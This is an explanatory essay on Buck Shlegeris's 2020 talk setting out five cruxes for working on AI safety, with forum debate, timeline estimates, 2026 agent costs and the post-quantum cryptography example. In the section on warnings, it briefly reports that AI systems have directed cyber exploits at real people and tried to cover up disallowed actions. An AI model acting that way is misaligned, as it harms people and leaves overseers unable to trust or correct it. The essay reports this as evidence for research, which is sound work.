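# Buck Shlegeris's talk "My personal cruxes for working on AI safety"

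## What argument does the talk make, and what does its 14 percent mean?

*My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020) is the edited transcript of a talk that Buck Shlegeris gave to the Stanford Effective Altruism club on 19 January 2020. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many had come to think that a technically able person should consider working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Shlegeris, who worked on AI safety for a living, broke his reasons for doing so into five claims and put a number on each. The product of the five numbers is about 14 percent.

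Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Two months before the talk, he wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that his job was about half technical work and half recruitment. For recruitment, he handled admissions and taught at workshops on AI risk, did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs, and managed grants that let people study machine learning for three months. The technical work was mathematics and code, most of which MIRI kept private.

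Shlegeris had gone to the club's meetings every Sunday in 2015, and he planned to speak for about an hour, with the students arguing with him as he went. He, Linchuan Zhang and Rob Bensinger edited a transcription service's text of the recording, and he said they occasionally had him say "smarter things than I actually said". He and Zhang also added notes, some of which qualify his spoken words. The edited transcript, posted on the EA Forum on 13 February, is therefore better evidence of what he thought that month than of what he said in the room. He warned that within a year he would probably find many of these views dumb.

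Readers liked the talk. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) mentions it in reviewing the year, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum Prize winners for February 2020* (2020) lists the post in first place, with a $750 prize. In the comments on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), adamShimi most enjoyed how often Shlegeris admitted that he did not know something. Max Dalton, returning to the post in 2022, thought it might be one of the best introductions of its length to the reasons for working on alignment.

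### The loose argument and the remedy

A crux is a belief you couldn't give up without changing your decision. The decision in the talk was whether Shlegeris should keep his job or do something else. He said at the outset that he would give the argument that persuaded him, which need not persuade anyone else. He invited the students to keep any piece that seemed sound on its own and discard the rest.

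Shlegeris first came across the argument for AI safety online at about 15. As he retold it, the argument was roughly that powerful AI systems would make the world very different, that nobody knows how to align them, and that almost any goal they might have would lead them to kill everyone. The conclusion was that some people should probably research how to align them. He found this compelling, but didn't understand it more deeply until a few years before the talk.

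His complaint is that the premises can all be true while the conclusion is bad advice. Suppose AI is 500 years away, and in 20 years somebody will either develop nanotechnology or achieve whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. Powerful AI would still be dangerous whenever it came. But the other technology would have remade the world centuries earlier, and anyone choosing a career now should attend to that instead. The loose argument has no premise about when AI will arrive or what will arrive before it, so it cannot tell this world from one in which safety research is urgent. (One student took the 20 years for a forecast. Shlegeris said that he did not expect whole-brain emulation so soon, and that he would care less about AI safety if he expected it before AI.)

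As a remedy, he proposed writing down every step that has to hold for the work to be useful, with a question mark wherever the justification is missing. Even poor justifications should be included. If someone believes a step because other effective altruists seem smart and believe it, they should say so, because that shows where the argument depends on trust. He relied on such trust himself. When asked how he chose technical problems, he said he mostly did what Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, thought would help. The chain of cruxes was for a different question, whether to change jobs.

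A student asked Shlegeris to define two terms in the chain. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can do all the kinds of thinking humans do, and a "big deal" as an event so disruptive that concrete plans reaching past it are pointless. For example, if aliens were due to invade in a year, nearly all of his five-year plans would be stupid. In a note he compared this with Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Shlegeris defined a "big deal" by its effect on planning rather than by the size of the change, so the term also covers a nuclear war. He needed that breadth because he wanted to ask which upheaval would come first.

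Commenters on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* questioned both definitions. Denise Melchin asked what share of human tasks a system had to master to count as AGI. A machine far better than people at half of them and hopeless at the rest would not qualify, yet it might transform the world just as much. Zhang replied that Shlegeris used the term for whatever systems would make technical safety work directly useful. This clarifies what Shlegeris meant, but it makes the term depend on the conclusion the argument is supposed to reach. AdamShimi questioned the definition of "big deal", citing Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which uses existing science to work out what life would be like in a world of emulated brains. The example suggests that planning past an upheaval may be harder and less certain rather than impossible. Shlegeris replied to other points in that comment but not to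 this one. If adamShimi is right, safety research keeps some of its value even when another upheaval comes before AGI, and the order of arrival matters less than the talk assumes.

### Five claims and their product

These are the five cruxes with the numbers that Shlegeris gave near the end of the talk. The last column is the running product.

| Crux | His number, given the cruxes above it | All cruxes so far |
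|---|---|---|
| AGI would be a big deal if it appeared in a world much like this one. | 95% | 95% |
| AGI is plausibly less than 50 years away, and it is the next big deal. | 60% | 57% |
| People can do good by thinking ahead about AGI. | 70% | 40% |
| Developers might use good alignment solutions if they had them. | 70% | 28% |
| His own research is the good kind. | 50% | 14% |

In decimals, 0.95 × 0.60 is 0.57, a further 0.70 brings that to 0.399, another 0.70 to 0.279, and the final 0.50 to 0.140.

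Multiplying the numbers works only if each is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier claims are true. The chance that two claims both hold is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Shlegeris said that he gets confused about this every time he does the exercise, and then settled on conditional numbers. This matters most for the last number. If nobody can do any good by thinking ahead, then no research from 2020 is the good kind, including his. His 50 percent therefore has to assume that early work can help. If he had already lowered it because early work might be useless, multiplying the numbers would count that doubt twice.

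The numbers are also rougher than they look. After one bad mistake, Shlegeris no longer let himself go above 95 percent, and he gave that number for AGI that is really cheap to run. The 50 percent came with a "maybe" and a question mark. Adding ten points to each of the last three numbers raises the product to 22 percent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 8 percent.

The third number has a different problem. Shlegeris himself said that it is more naturally a weighting than a probability. The probability that thinking ahead does any good at all can differ widely from how much good it does compared with later work. A weight of 0.7 would mean that a year of early research is worth 0.7 of a year of late research. Earlier in the talk, he had guessed that many safety researchers would rate work done in the year AGI arrives at five or ten times the value of work done in 2020. Using those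 ratios as weights of 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the product to 4 or 2 percent. The product is then a discounted value rather than a probability, because it multiplies four probabilities by a weight.

Shlegeris gave the 14 percent figure in a note after the talk, and added that it was somewhat lower than his intuitive enthusiasm for his work. The comparison is hard to interpret because enthusiasm has no natural scale from 0 to 100. He may have set some of the numbers too low, he may have been more enthusiastic than his reasons warranted, or the chain may leave out some ways his work could do good.

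### A 14 percent chance of what?

G Gordon Worley III, commenting on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* the day it appeared, was instead surprised that the figure was so high. He thought any particular person's work on AI safety had less than a 1 percent chance of producing good outcomes, but was worth doing anyway because the potential benefit is so large.

A commenter called reallyeli agreed with the intuition but asked what the 14 percent was a chance of. RomeoStevens answered that it was the chance that the whole stack of claims is true in the direction that favours working on AI over working on something else. Reallyeli replied that someone looking back from the future could ask whether their work had obviously and directly saved the world, or whether they would choose the same career again knowing how everything turned out. The answers could differ a great deal, and reallyeli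 suspected that Worley and Shlegeris had different questions in mind. RomeoStevens objected that judging a choice by its outcome is different from judging it by what one knew beforehand, and has its own cruxes. Shlegeris did not join the thread, which ended with reallyeli unsure whether reallyeli and RomeoStevens disagreed.

RomeoStevens's reading fits the talk best, and it makes the two figures compatible. All five claims can be true while one researcher's work has no effect, because the idea fails or because a colleague would have found it a year later. If the probability that all five claims are true is 14 percent, and a given person's work makes a difference in about one in fourteen of those cases, the result is the 1 percent that Worley set as his upper limit. This reconciliation is weakest at the fifth crux, where "the good kind" might mean research aimed at the right problem or research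 that makes progress on it. If Shlegeris meant the second, his 50 percent already includes much of the success that Worley doubted, and the two men did disagree.

Either way, a probability alone cannot determine which career to choose. In a hypothetical case, a safety job has a 14 percent chance of doing 100 units of good, and another job has a 90 percent chance of doing 10. The safety job has the higher expected good, at 14 units to 9. If success did only half as much good, its expected good would fall to 7 units, and the other job would be better. Even with a chance of half a percent, which is well inside Worley's range, the safety job would be better if success did more than 1,800 units of good. Worley mentions the amount of good at stake in his comment but gives no figure. The five cruxes address the alternatives only indirectly, through the question of whether some other upheaval will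 come first.

AdamShimi similarly wrote that the talk gives a "priority" argument, about whether AI safety is the most important thing a person could work on. This is a stricter test than whether anyone should work on it at all. Pure mathematics would always fail the stricter test, yet he thought the world was clearly better with some mathematicians. Shlegeris called this a good point but was unsure about the example of mathematicians.

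When Shlegeris chose his employer, he made a comparison much better suited to such a decision. He could have tried to work for Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and he asked Christiano how much worse his work would be if he went to MIRI instead. Christiano said it would be four times worse. Shlegeris still went to MIRI, because his functional programming skills suited it better and he was not sure Christiano was right about which research mattered. He also told the students that he gives projects he really enjoys a bonus of two or three times. No single claim in the chain reduces the product by more than half, so a bonus of that size could easily decide between two jobs that are about equally good according to the cruxes.

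### Other ways for research to do good

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, accepted the reasoning but said that most of it did not apply to him. The talk assumes that research helps by solving the technical problem of alignment. In a comment on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shah listed other ways it can help. It trains people who can tackle the problem later, when there is more evidence about what powerful systems look like. It makes the safety field credible, so that the companies building AI turn to it for advice. It can also influence strategy, for instance by showing which systems are risky, since nobody wants to build an unsafe one. Only the first two of the talk's five claims were therefore cruxes for Shah, and the product of their probabilities is 57 percent.

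Part of the increase from 14 to 57 percent comes from leaving out the conditions on Shah's own routes to doing good, which he put no numbers on. Training people helps only if they go on to do useful work, and credibility helps only if developers act on the advice, a condition close to the fourth crux. So 57 percent is the chance that the claims Shah still needs are true, not his chance of doing good.

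Shlegeris agreed that these routes were plausible and important, and thought it useful for researchers to consider which one they were aiming for. He had already told another commenter, Khorton, that many safety researchers hope to have an impact by building a strong research community, and that partly for this reason they tend to do different research from his. He added that a community seems a more plausible way to affect the world 50 years out than any one person's results. If so, the 50-year limit in the second crux could also be relaxed a little, because he set it because he doubted that his own results could matter for longer than that.

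Shah's objection also applies to Shlegeris's own job. The fifth crux concerns his research, which was about half of what he did at MIRI. The other half was field building, which included workshops, interviews and retraining grants, and its value does not depend on whether his own mathematics was the good kind. The 14 percent leaves out the field building, which may be one reason it is lower than his enthusiasm would suggest.

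## Why did he expect AGI to matter, and to come before other upheavals?

The first two cruxes are the ones Shah kept. The first is that AGI would be a big deal in a world much like this one. Shlegeris reasoned that humans have arranged much of the world to suit human wants, and that a very intelligent machine could rearrange it to suit something else, which might be very good or very bad. He specified a world like this one because AGI would change much less in a world that already had emulated brains.

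One student suggested that AGI might refuse to cooperate with people but have no interest in harming them, and so change little. Shlegeris agreed that this would defeat the claim but thought it unlikely. The objection he took most seriously was his own, that he had not mentioned how much AGI would cost.

### The price of an hour of thinking

The price he meant was the cost of running the machine long enough to do an hour of a human thinker's work. He took $500,000 as roughly the most any human earns in an hour, which is a billion dollars a year spread over 2,000 working hours. Almost nobody would pay that for a machine as clever as an average person, so the world would hardly change. At $100, roughly the hourly cost of a trained knowledge worker in a rich country, he expected life to get "pretty interesting". At $10 it would be "really, really wild", and at $1 "just absurd".

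He then suggested imagining that the price starts at $10,000 an hour and halves every 18 months, as in Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of transistors. The price would reach $100 after about 6.6 halvings, or 10 years. It would then fall tenfold every 5 years, to $10 after 15 years and $1 after 20.

Shlegeris himself expected a quicker change, with the price dropping by factors of ten over a couple of years, from far too expensive to very cheap. He would have been very surprised if AGI stayed too expensive to use, because he thought most of the cost would go into training it. He also argued that people usually first do something valuable when it costs about as much as it is worth, so the first AGI would earn little profit and the big economic changes would come as the price fell.

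A commenter on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* saw a tension between the first crux, in which AGI matters because it becomes cheap and common, and the later safety argument, which treats AGI as a single system that is dangerous when somebody first builds it. The commenter wondered whether the first crux was only a reason to put AGI ahead of other causes, with no bearing on how dangerous it is. Shlegeris had partly connected cost to danger during the talk, saying that if a machine costs an absurd amount to run, nobody can run it long enough for anything bad to happen. But a student pointed out that an expensive machine might still be worth buying if it thought much faster than a person. Shlegeris agreed, saying he knew traders who earned thousands of dollars an hour and would be worth speeding up.

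His one estimate of where the price might end up came from people he trusted, who had worked out that renting enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $6 an hour. They had no public source for it. They estimated how much useful computation the brain does, then looked up what Amazon charged for that much computing. As part of the estimate, they argued that the brain's components are too noisy for it to depend on the strength of a synapse's firing to more than about three decimal places. He called the result an uncertain median guess and said it was probably somewhat less than the price of running an emulated brain.

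Later in 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a report on the same question, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough, given the right software, and his estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17. If $6 an hour buys the middle of that range, the ends cost 6 cents and $600 an hour. Even $600 is far below $500,000, so the uncertainty doesn't change Shlegeris's conclusion that the cost of hardware was not the obstacle to AGI.

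### What AI labor costs in 2026

In December 2025 Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, calculated the hourly cost of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, by dividing what an agent cost to run on a task by the hours a person would need for it. He used test data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an agent fails half the time. At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of their ability they cost much more. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, and it failed half of them.

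Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as agents took on longer tasks. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high. His method has another problem. It uses the budget allowed for each task, which has to be large enough for the most expensive tasks that count towards a model's score, so it overstates what a typical task costs. When one looks only at successful runs near each model's limit, and prices the text that the models processed at list rates, the cost is about 3 percent of the human cost, with no upward trend. Three percent of $120 is $3.60. (Agents probably succeed more often on cheap tasks, so this errs in the other direction.)

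These agents can't do everything a person can, so the world isn't somewhere between "really, really wild" and "just absurd", as Shlegeris's scenario would imply at $3.60 an hour. He had imagined a machine that could do all human thinking, at a price that started high and then fell. Instead, the price was low early, and the range of work the agents can do has been growing.

METR (2026) measured one consequence of this in July, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors said that cutting the training time by another 1 percent took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents on the same problem and looked for the budget at which a human would have achieved as much, which was up to about $3,000 for the best agents. Agents were better value than humans only below that budget, because they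 ran out of ideas sooner. Two older models found no real improvement. Running experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts, so most of that cost would remain even if the agents' thinking were free. Stronger models have come out since July, but the result shows why we can't yet put a single hourly price on AI labor.

AI companies are still buying a great deal of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the daily dollar figure by those hours gives about $53 an hour, but this mixes a median with an average. The true average is probably higher, since the heaviest users use up to $23,000 worth a day, according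 to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). An hour of agent running time is also not equivalent to an hour of human work.

A survey in the same OpenAI report comes closer to the comparison that Shlegeris wanted. The median of 101 respondents would have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The respondents work at a company that makes agents, and the question was hypothetical, with nothing at stake. Still, their answers suggest that they think the agents are worth more than their price.

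### Sixty years without AGI

Shlegeris limited the second crux to 50 years because he doubted that his research could matter beyond that. He found it particularly hard to see how he could improve a single event 50 years away. If he learned that AGI could not arrive in that time, he would rethink his life plans, even if nothing else was going to change the world first.

He made a first estimate of the date using Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. He explained it with an urn from which God draws a ball every year that people try to build AGI. If the ball is white, they succeed. Nobody knows what share of the balls is white, so every share from zero to one starts out equally likely. Each failed year makes lower shares more likely relative to higher ones. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is 1/(n+2).

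Shlegeris counted 60 failed years since 1960, which makes the chance of success in the next year 1 in 62. The chance of failing in all of the next 50 years is 61/62 × 62/63 × … × 110/111, which simplifies to 61/111. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 61/111, or 45 percent, though Shlegeris said about 40. (He dated the first AI conference to 1960. The Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the first, met in 1956, and starting there gives 43 percent.) The chance reaches one half after 61 years, because under this rule the median wait is always about as long as the wait so far.

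A student objected that a year was an arbitrary step, and that God might as well draw a ball every second. Shlegeris replied that shorter steps make success less likely at each draw but allow more draws. A calculation in months supports him, since 720 past failures and 600 future draws give a probability of 1 − 721/1321, or 45 percent again.

The choice of what to count makes far more difference. Suppose God draws a ball each time a researcher finishes a year of thinking about AI. The chance of AGI then reaches one half when the total work ever done in the field has doubled, which happens soon if the field is growing fast. Shlegeris thought it would take ten years or less. If the total doubled every ten years for 50 years, it would end up 32 times as large, and the chance would be 97 percent.

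He was most convinced by a related argument, that AGI may need machine learning about as good as it was in 2020, plus many clever people who decide at 18 to work on it. He guessed that ten times as many people were making that decision as ten years before. If AGI takes some unknown number of such people, it should come much sooner than a count of calendar years suggests. He also mentioned estimates based on the computing needed to train a network the size of a human brain, or of the genome, but gave no results. He said that "today" he felt about 70 percent confident of AGI within 50 years. That is between the 45 percent from counting years and the 97 percent from counting researchers, but he did not calculate it from either.

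### The new demon and the film *Psycho*

The students asked what the rule implied about the risk of summoning a demon next year. Shlegeris answered that people had been trying for about 5,000 years, so the chance was small. The chance over the next 50 years comes to about 1 percent.

A commenter on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* thought Shlegeris's argument deserved harsher criticism than it had received. If someone invents a new demon and fails once to summon it, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of success next year and a 96 percent chance over 50 years. It gives a far lower chance of summoning any demon at all, even though that includes the new one. The same problem arises with the theory that *Psycho*, released in 1960, secretly hypnotises its viewers and will one day let Alfred Hitchcock take over the world. Like AGI, this has had 60 years to happen and hasn't, so the rule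 gives it the same odds. It also gives those odds to the theory that Hitchcock, the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird* and the inventor of the Etch A Sketch will all do this at once, since their works date from the same year. But all three succeeding can't be as likely as Hitchcock succeeding, unless his success guarantees the others'.

The commenter traced the problem to the starting assumption. If every share of white balls is equally likely, the chance of AGI in the first year is 50 percent. With monthly instead of yearly steps, the first-year chance is 92 percent, so the size of the step matters a lot at the start, though hardly at all after 60 years. People disagree about whether the chance of AGI in 50 years is substantial, say 30 or 40 percent, or negligible, say one in a thousand. A rule that begins at 50 percent for a single year nearly settles that question before any evidence comes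 in. A student at the talk had made much the same point, that with a suitable starting assumption you can get any answer you like. Shlegeris replied only that, in his experience, people who use the rule seem to make fewer idiotic predictions.

The rule is a check on wild claims, and applying it requires a separate reason to think the event is possible. There are such reasons for AGI, since brains exist and thousands of able people are trying to match them, but none for Hitchcock's plot. Those reasons still don't determine what number to start from.

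Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, tried to supply the number in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He replaced Laplace's 50 percent chance of success on the first try with a much lower one, based on evidence such as how often ambitious research projects succeed. If that first chance is 1 in N, the chance after n failures becomes 1/(n+N), and Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. After 60 failed years, the chance of AGI in the next 50 is 24 percent if N is 100, 12 percent if N is 300, and 4.5 percent if N is 1,000. Davidson also counted researchers and computing power in addition to years, which raised his figures. His central estimate was about 8 percent by 2036, compared with the 21 percent that Laplace's rule in calendar years gives for 2020 to 2036.

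These objections would not necessarily change anyone's choice of career. One reply on the forum said that timelines alone would justify giving up the second crux only if the chance of transformative AI within 50 years were below about 10 percent. Another suggested that even at 2 percent, the effective altruism movement should have 20 or 30 people working on the problem. The commenter's objection seriously weakens the 45 percent estimate, but it brings the figure below 10 percent only if one starts from a very pessimistic estimate.

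### Which upheaval comes first

Shlegeris ranked the events that might come before AGI from most to least likely. He put biosecurity risks first. He ranked stable dystopias, nuclear or major-power war, and whole-brain emulation equally in second place, followed by climate change, and then supervolcanoes and asteroids.

He put natural disasters last because so few in the Earth's history would have killed everyone. That record can't be used to judge climate change, which humans are causing, but his impression was that experts thought it quite unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. A stable dystopia, as he described it, was an empire with immortal rulers, perfect surveillance and machines that read minds. He saw no technical reason why it couldn't exist, and thought it might be a lot easier to build than AGI. Scanning was an obstacle to brain emulation because, he said, fitting a tiny radio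 transmitter to each of the brain's 100 billion neurons would make the brain catch fire.

His main reason for putting AGI ahead of all these was that he expected it soon. He also pointed out that many people had jobs building powerful machine learning systems, while very few were trying to kill everyone with a bioweapon. He could easily imagine that no very clever person would ever devote their life to that, but could hardly imagine a world in which nobody tried to build clever machines. This is a good argument about deliberate attacks, but it does less to rule out accidents or natural pandemics. Covid-19 was already spreading in China when he spoke. It went on to kill millions of people, though it did not make long-term plans pointless and so was not a big deal in his sense.

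He also applied Laplace's rule to nuclear war. He argued that the world had had nuclear weapons for about 80 years, so anyone who gave even odds of a war with China within three years needed to explain what had changed. The rule does give under 4 percent over three years, but over 50 years it gives 38 percent, not far below its 45 percent for AGI. Zhang's note gives a reason to think the historical record makes the risk look too low, since only people who survived can look back on it.

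Shlegeris's own numbers imply a smaller chance than this that something else comes first. He gave 70 percent for AGI within 50 years and 60 percent for the whole crux, so if AGI arrives in that time, the chance that it comes first is 60/70, or about 86 percent, which leaves 14 percent for all its rivals together. If we apply Laplace's rule to both AGI and nuclear war and treat them as independent, war alone comes first in about 18 percent of the cases where AGI arrives within 50 years. He expected AGI sooner than the rule implies, which would lower that figure. But he had ranked biosecurity above war, and the 14 percent has to cover both, so it looks somewhat low.

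### Smooth growth and the forecasts of 2026

Near the end, a student asked Shlegeris where he disagreed with Paul Christiano. Shlegeris answered that Christiano thinks the world is "metaphorically more made of liquids than solids". On this view, research is the sum of many people's contributions, and AGI should be worth half a trillion dollars in some year before the year it is worth a trillion. Christiano drew support from economic history. World output had doubled about every 20 years for a century or so, and more slowly before that, and a sudden large drop in the doubling time would surprise him. He therefore expected the economy to double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Shlegeris took such curve-fitting less seriously. He added in a note that doubling times had fallen from 600 years to 200 in the Industrial Revolution, a bigger drop than the one he had implied would surprise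 Christiano.

The disagreement matters for both cruxes. If Christiano is right, people will live through years of increasingly valuable AI before AGI arrives, and the point beyond which planning is useless will be hard to find. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Inside the AI companies, the rise has been steep but so far continuous. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes recent growth in use by the company's researchers, valued at list prices. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October, the share of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent, though researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks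 at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. I count this as evidence for Christiano's view, though use that doubles every month leaves little time to react.

AI companies now give dates much closer than any in the talk. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was a few years away. These goals and predictions come from people selling the technology, but some of them are also alarmed by it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

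There is evidence on the other side. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that such work remained challenging for frontier agents, though the findings were tentative. OpenAI staff still complained about the agents' research judgment, although one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. An automated AI researcher also need not be AGI in Shlegeris's sense, because AI research is only part of the thinking that humans do. Even if the companies' dates are 20 years too early, AGI would still arrive well within the 50 years he allowed.

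## Could research done in 2020 help with systems not yet built?

The third crux in Shlegeris's *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* was that people could already answer some technical questions in a way that would make AI go better later. If that was false, researchers in 2020 might have had nothing useful to do about AGI, even if it was coming soon and before any other upheaval. Shlegeris called the claim "kind of sketchy" and thought people didn't challenge it enough. Before defending it, he gave the students two arguments against it: problems tend to solve themselves, and thinking ahead about technology is so hard that he could name only one case where it had been useful.

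### Food for the trip to Mars

Most possible designs for a spaceship to Mars do not carry enough food for the journey. Shlegeris thought it would be stupid to work on this problem in advance, because people do not want to starve and will pack enough to eat. Similarly, billions of people could die if everyone bought a car with a gun in the steering wheel that shot the driver, but nobody would buy one. He considered this a good default argument about future dangers. Anyone who thinks AI safety needs early work has to explain how AI differs from the spaceship and the car.

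On the forum, adamShimi suggested that the two examples share three features: people have personal and economic incentives to avoid the disaster, the problem is obvious to anyone who faces it, and there is still time to fix it once it becomes obvious. He doubted that AGI had all three.

Shlegeris's reply was fairly optimistic. Almost nobody wants to kill everyone, and a system that is not aligned with its users is much less useful to them, though developers might also have strong incentives to be reckless and deploy quickly. He thought the problems might be fairly obvious if AI improved continuously, because weaker systems would do some damage before any system could cause a catastrophe. People could then put more effort into aligning the stronger ones. These last two points depend on gradual progress, which Christiano expected more confidently than Shlegeris did.

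Such warnings have now arrived. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that their developers had disallowed. This supports Shlegeris's guess about visibility, but it doesn't show whether developers will have enough time to fix the underlying problem. Such failures are also much harder to diagnose than missing food, since Lindsey's team often has to investigate what a model was "thinking" before anyone can say what went wrong.

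Neel Nanda, another commenter on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, expected developers to solve the obvious problems before deploying AGI even if no safety field existed. Safety research would therefore make the most difference on subtle problems. This is a good answer to the Mars example, but it makes the third crux harder to satisfy, because subtle problems are the ones people are least likely to identify years ahead.

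### The cryptographers' head start

Shlegeris could name only one useful case, quantum-resistant cryptography. A powerful quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used encryption method, and cryptographers started designing replacements long before anyone could build such a machine. He thought they did this less out of foresight than because they were "crypto nerds who like solving random theoretical problems". A student added that the cryptographers still had an easier task than AI safety researchers, because they had a fairly precise definition of a quantum computer, while nobody had one of AGI.

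Shlegeris was at least partly wrong about the motive. Curiosity may have produced many of the ideas, but people worried about future quantum computers turned them into something companies could install. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for designs to replace the vulnerable methods. It was still choosing among them when he spoke, and it published its first three standards in 2024.

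The standards then turned out to be useful against a different threat. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods now used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. They do not affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematical principles. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, suggesting that "post-AI" might be a better name for the standards than "post-quantum".

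This example supports Shlegeris's argument better than the one he gave. NIST took about eight years to get from requesting proposals to publishing its first standards, so a company that had to wait for a replacement to be invented could not have promised to switch within months. The designers didn't have to predict that AI would find the weaknesses. An alternative based on different mathematics was enough, and they had one because they were preparing for quantum computers. They were partly lucky, since a method chosen to resist quantum computers could have had the same weakness as the old ones.

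Preparation has not made every new design safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used a Claude model in July to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. No production system was at risk. In November Anthropic shared further results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the NIST standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which already needed far too much to be practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. It does reduce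 the expected benefit of larger keys, because security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly with key size than cryptographers had believed.

CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also judges readiness by the ability to switch algorithms rather than by faith in a single one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, considers the middle of such a transition the perfect time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the attacks show which of the new mathematical problems deserve confidence.

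Alignment researchers in 2020 had no equivalent of this process, in which a cryptographer can publish a scheme, invite everyone to attack it, and recognise a successful attack. The student's point about definitions therefore still holds, and the success of the NIST standards is only weak evidence that early work on AGI would succeed.

### A computer on a USB drive

Shlegeris's main answer to the student was that you can work on an easier version of a problem, which he called a relaxation, without knowing what AGI will look like. His example was an infinitely fast computer on a USB drive. It could run any machine learning method, or search every possible program for the one that does best on some measure, so it could do everything machine learning can do and more. But Shlegeris did not know how to use it to make a drug for a particular disease. He also wasn't quite sure how to use it to make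 a million dollars on the stock market safely, though he was relatively optimistic that he could work that out.

Choosing the measure is part of the difficulty, because the program that scores highest may do so in a way you never wanted. Unlimited computing power would not solve this, and might make it worse.

If you could align a machine learning system, you could run it on the USB computer, so you would know one safe way to use the computer. Shlegeris thought that a solution to the easier problem of using the computer safely might partly carry over to aligning real systems. Failing to find a solution would also be worth knowing, since it would mean that nobody knew how to align machine learning either and that he was "going to be pretty screwed" when the real systems came along.

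His other relaxation was to assume an ideal neural network, which learns extremely well from whatever examples you give it. A student asked whether it would help if the network were as easy to understand as a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs. Shlegeris said that even linear models have the problem of outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that captures what you want. He was already assuming away inner alignment, the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that goal. Another student suggested pretending that the AGI was a human. Shlegeris thought this made the problem too easy, because most humans won't try to kill you.

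Shlegeris claimed that such work was possible in 2020, then told the students, "Fight me". The logic of relaxations is sound, but it shows only that a solution to the real problem would also solve the easier one, not that the easier problem is the best place to start. People might learn to align machine learning systems by experimenting on them, in which case the best use of the infinitely fast computer would be to run one of those systems.

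### Security from the start

Most of Shlegeris's confidence in early work came from an analogy with computer security that his colleagues at MIRI often used. In the analogy, programmers must write an operating system with no security bugs for a satellite that will carry nuclear weapons in space for 40 years. Some early decisions about how to write the software make it drastically easier or harder to prove secure. The programmers would therefore want to know how to build a secure system before starting the difficult engineering, since adding security at the end may mean starting again.

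This is a good argument for thinking about safety at the start of a project, but a weaker one for starting in 2020. The satellite's programmers know they are writing an operating system and can choose its design, whereas MIRI's researchers did not know what design an AGI would have and were not building the leading AI systems. Their early work could help only if it fitted the design somebody else chose.

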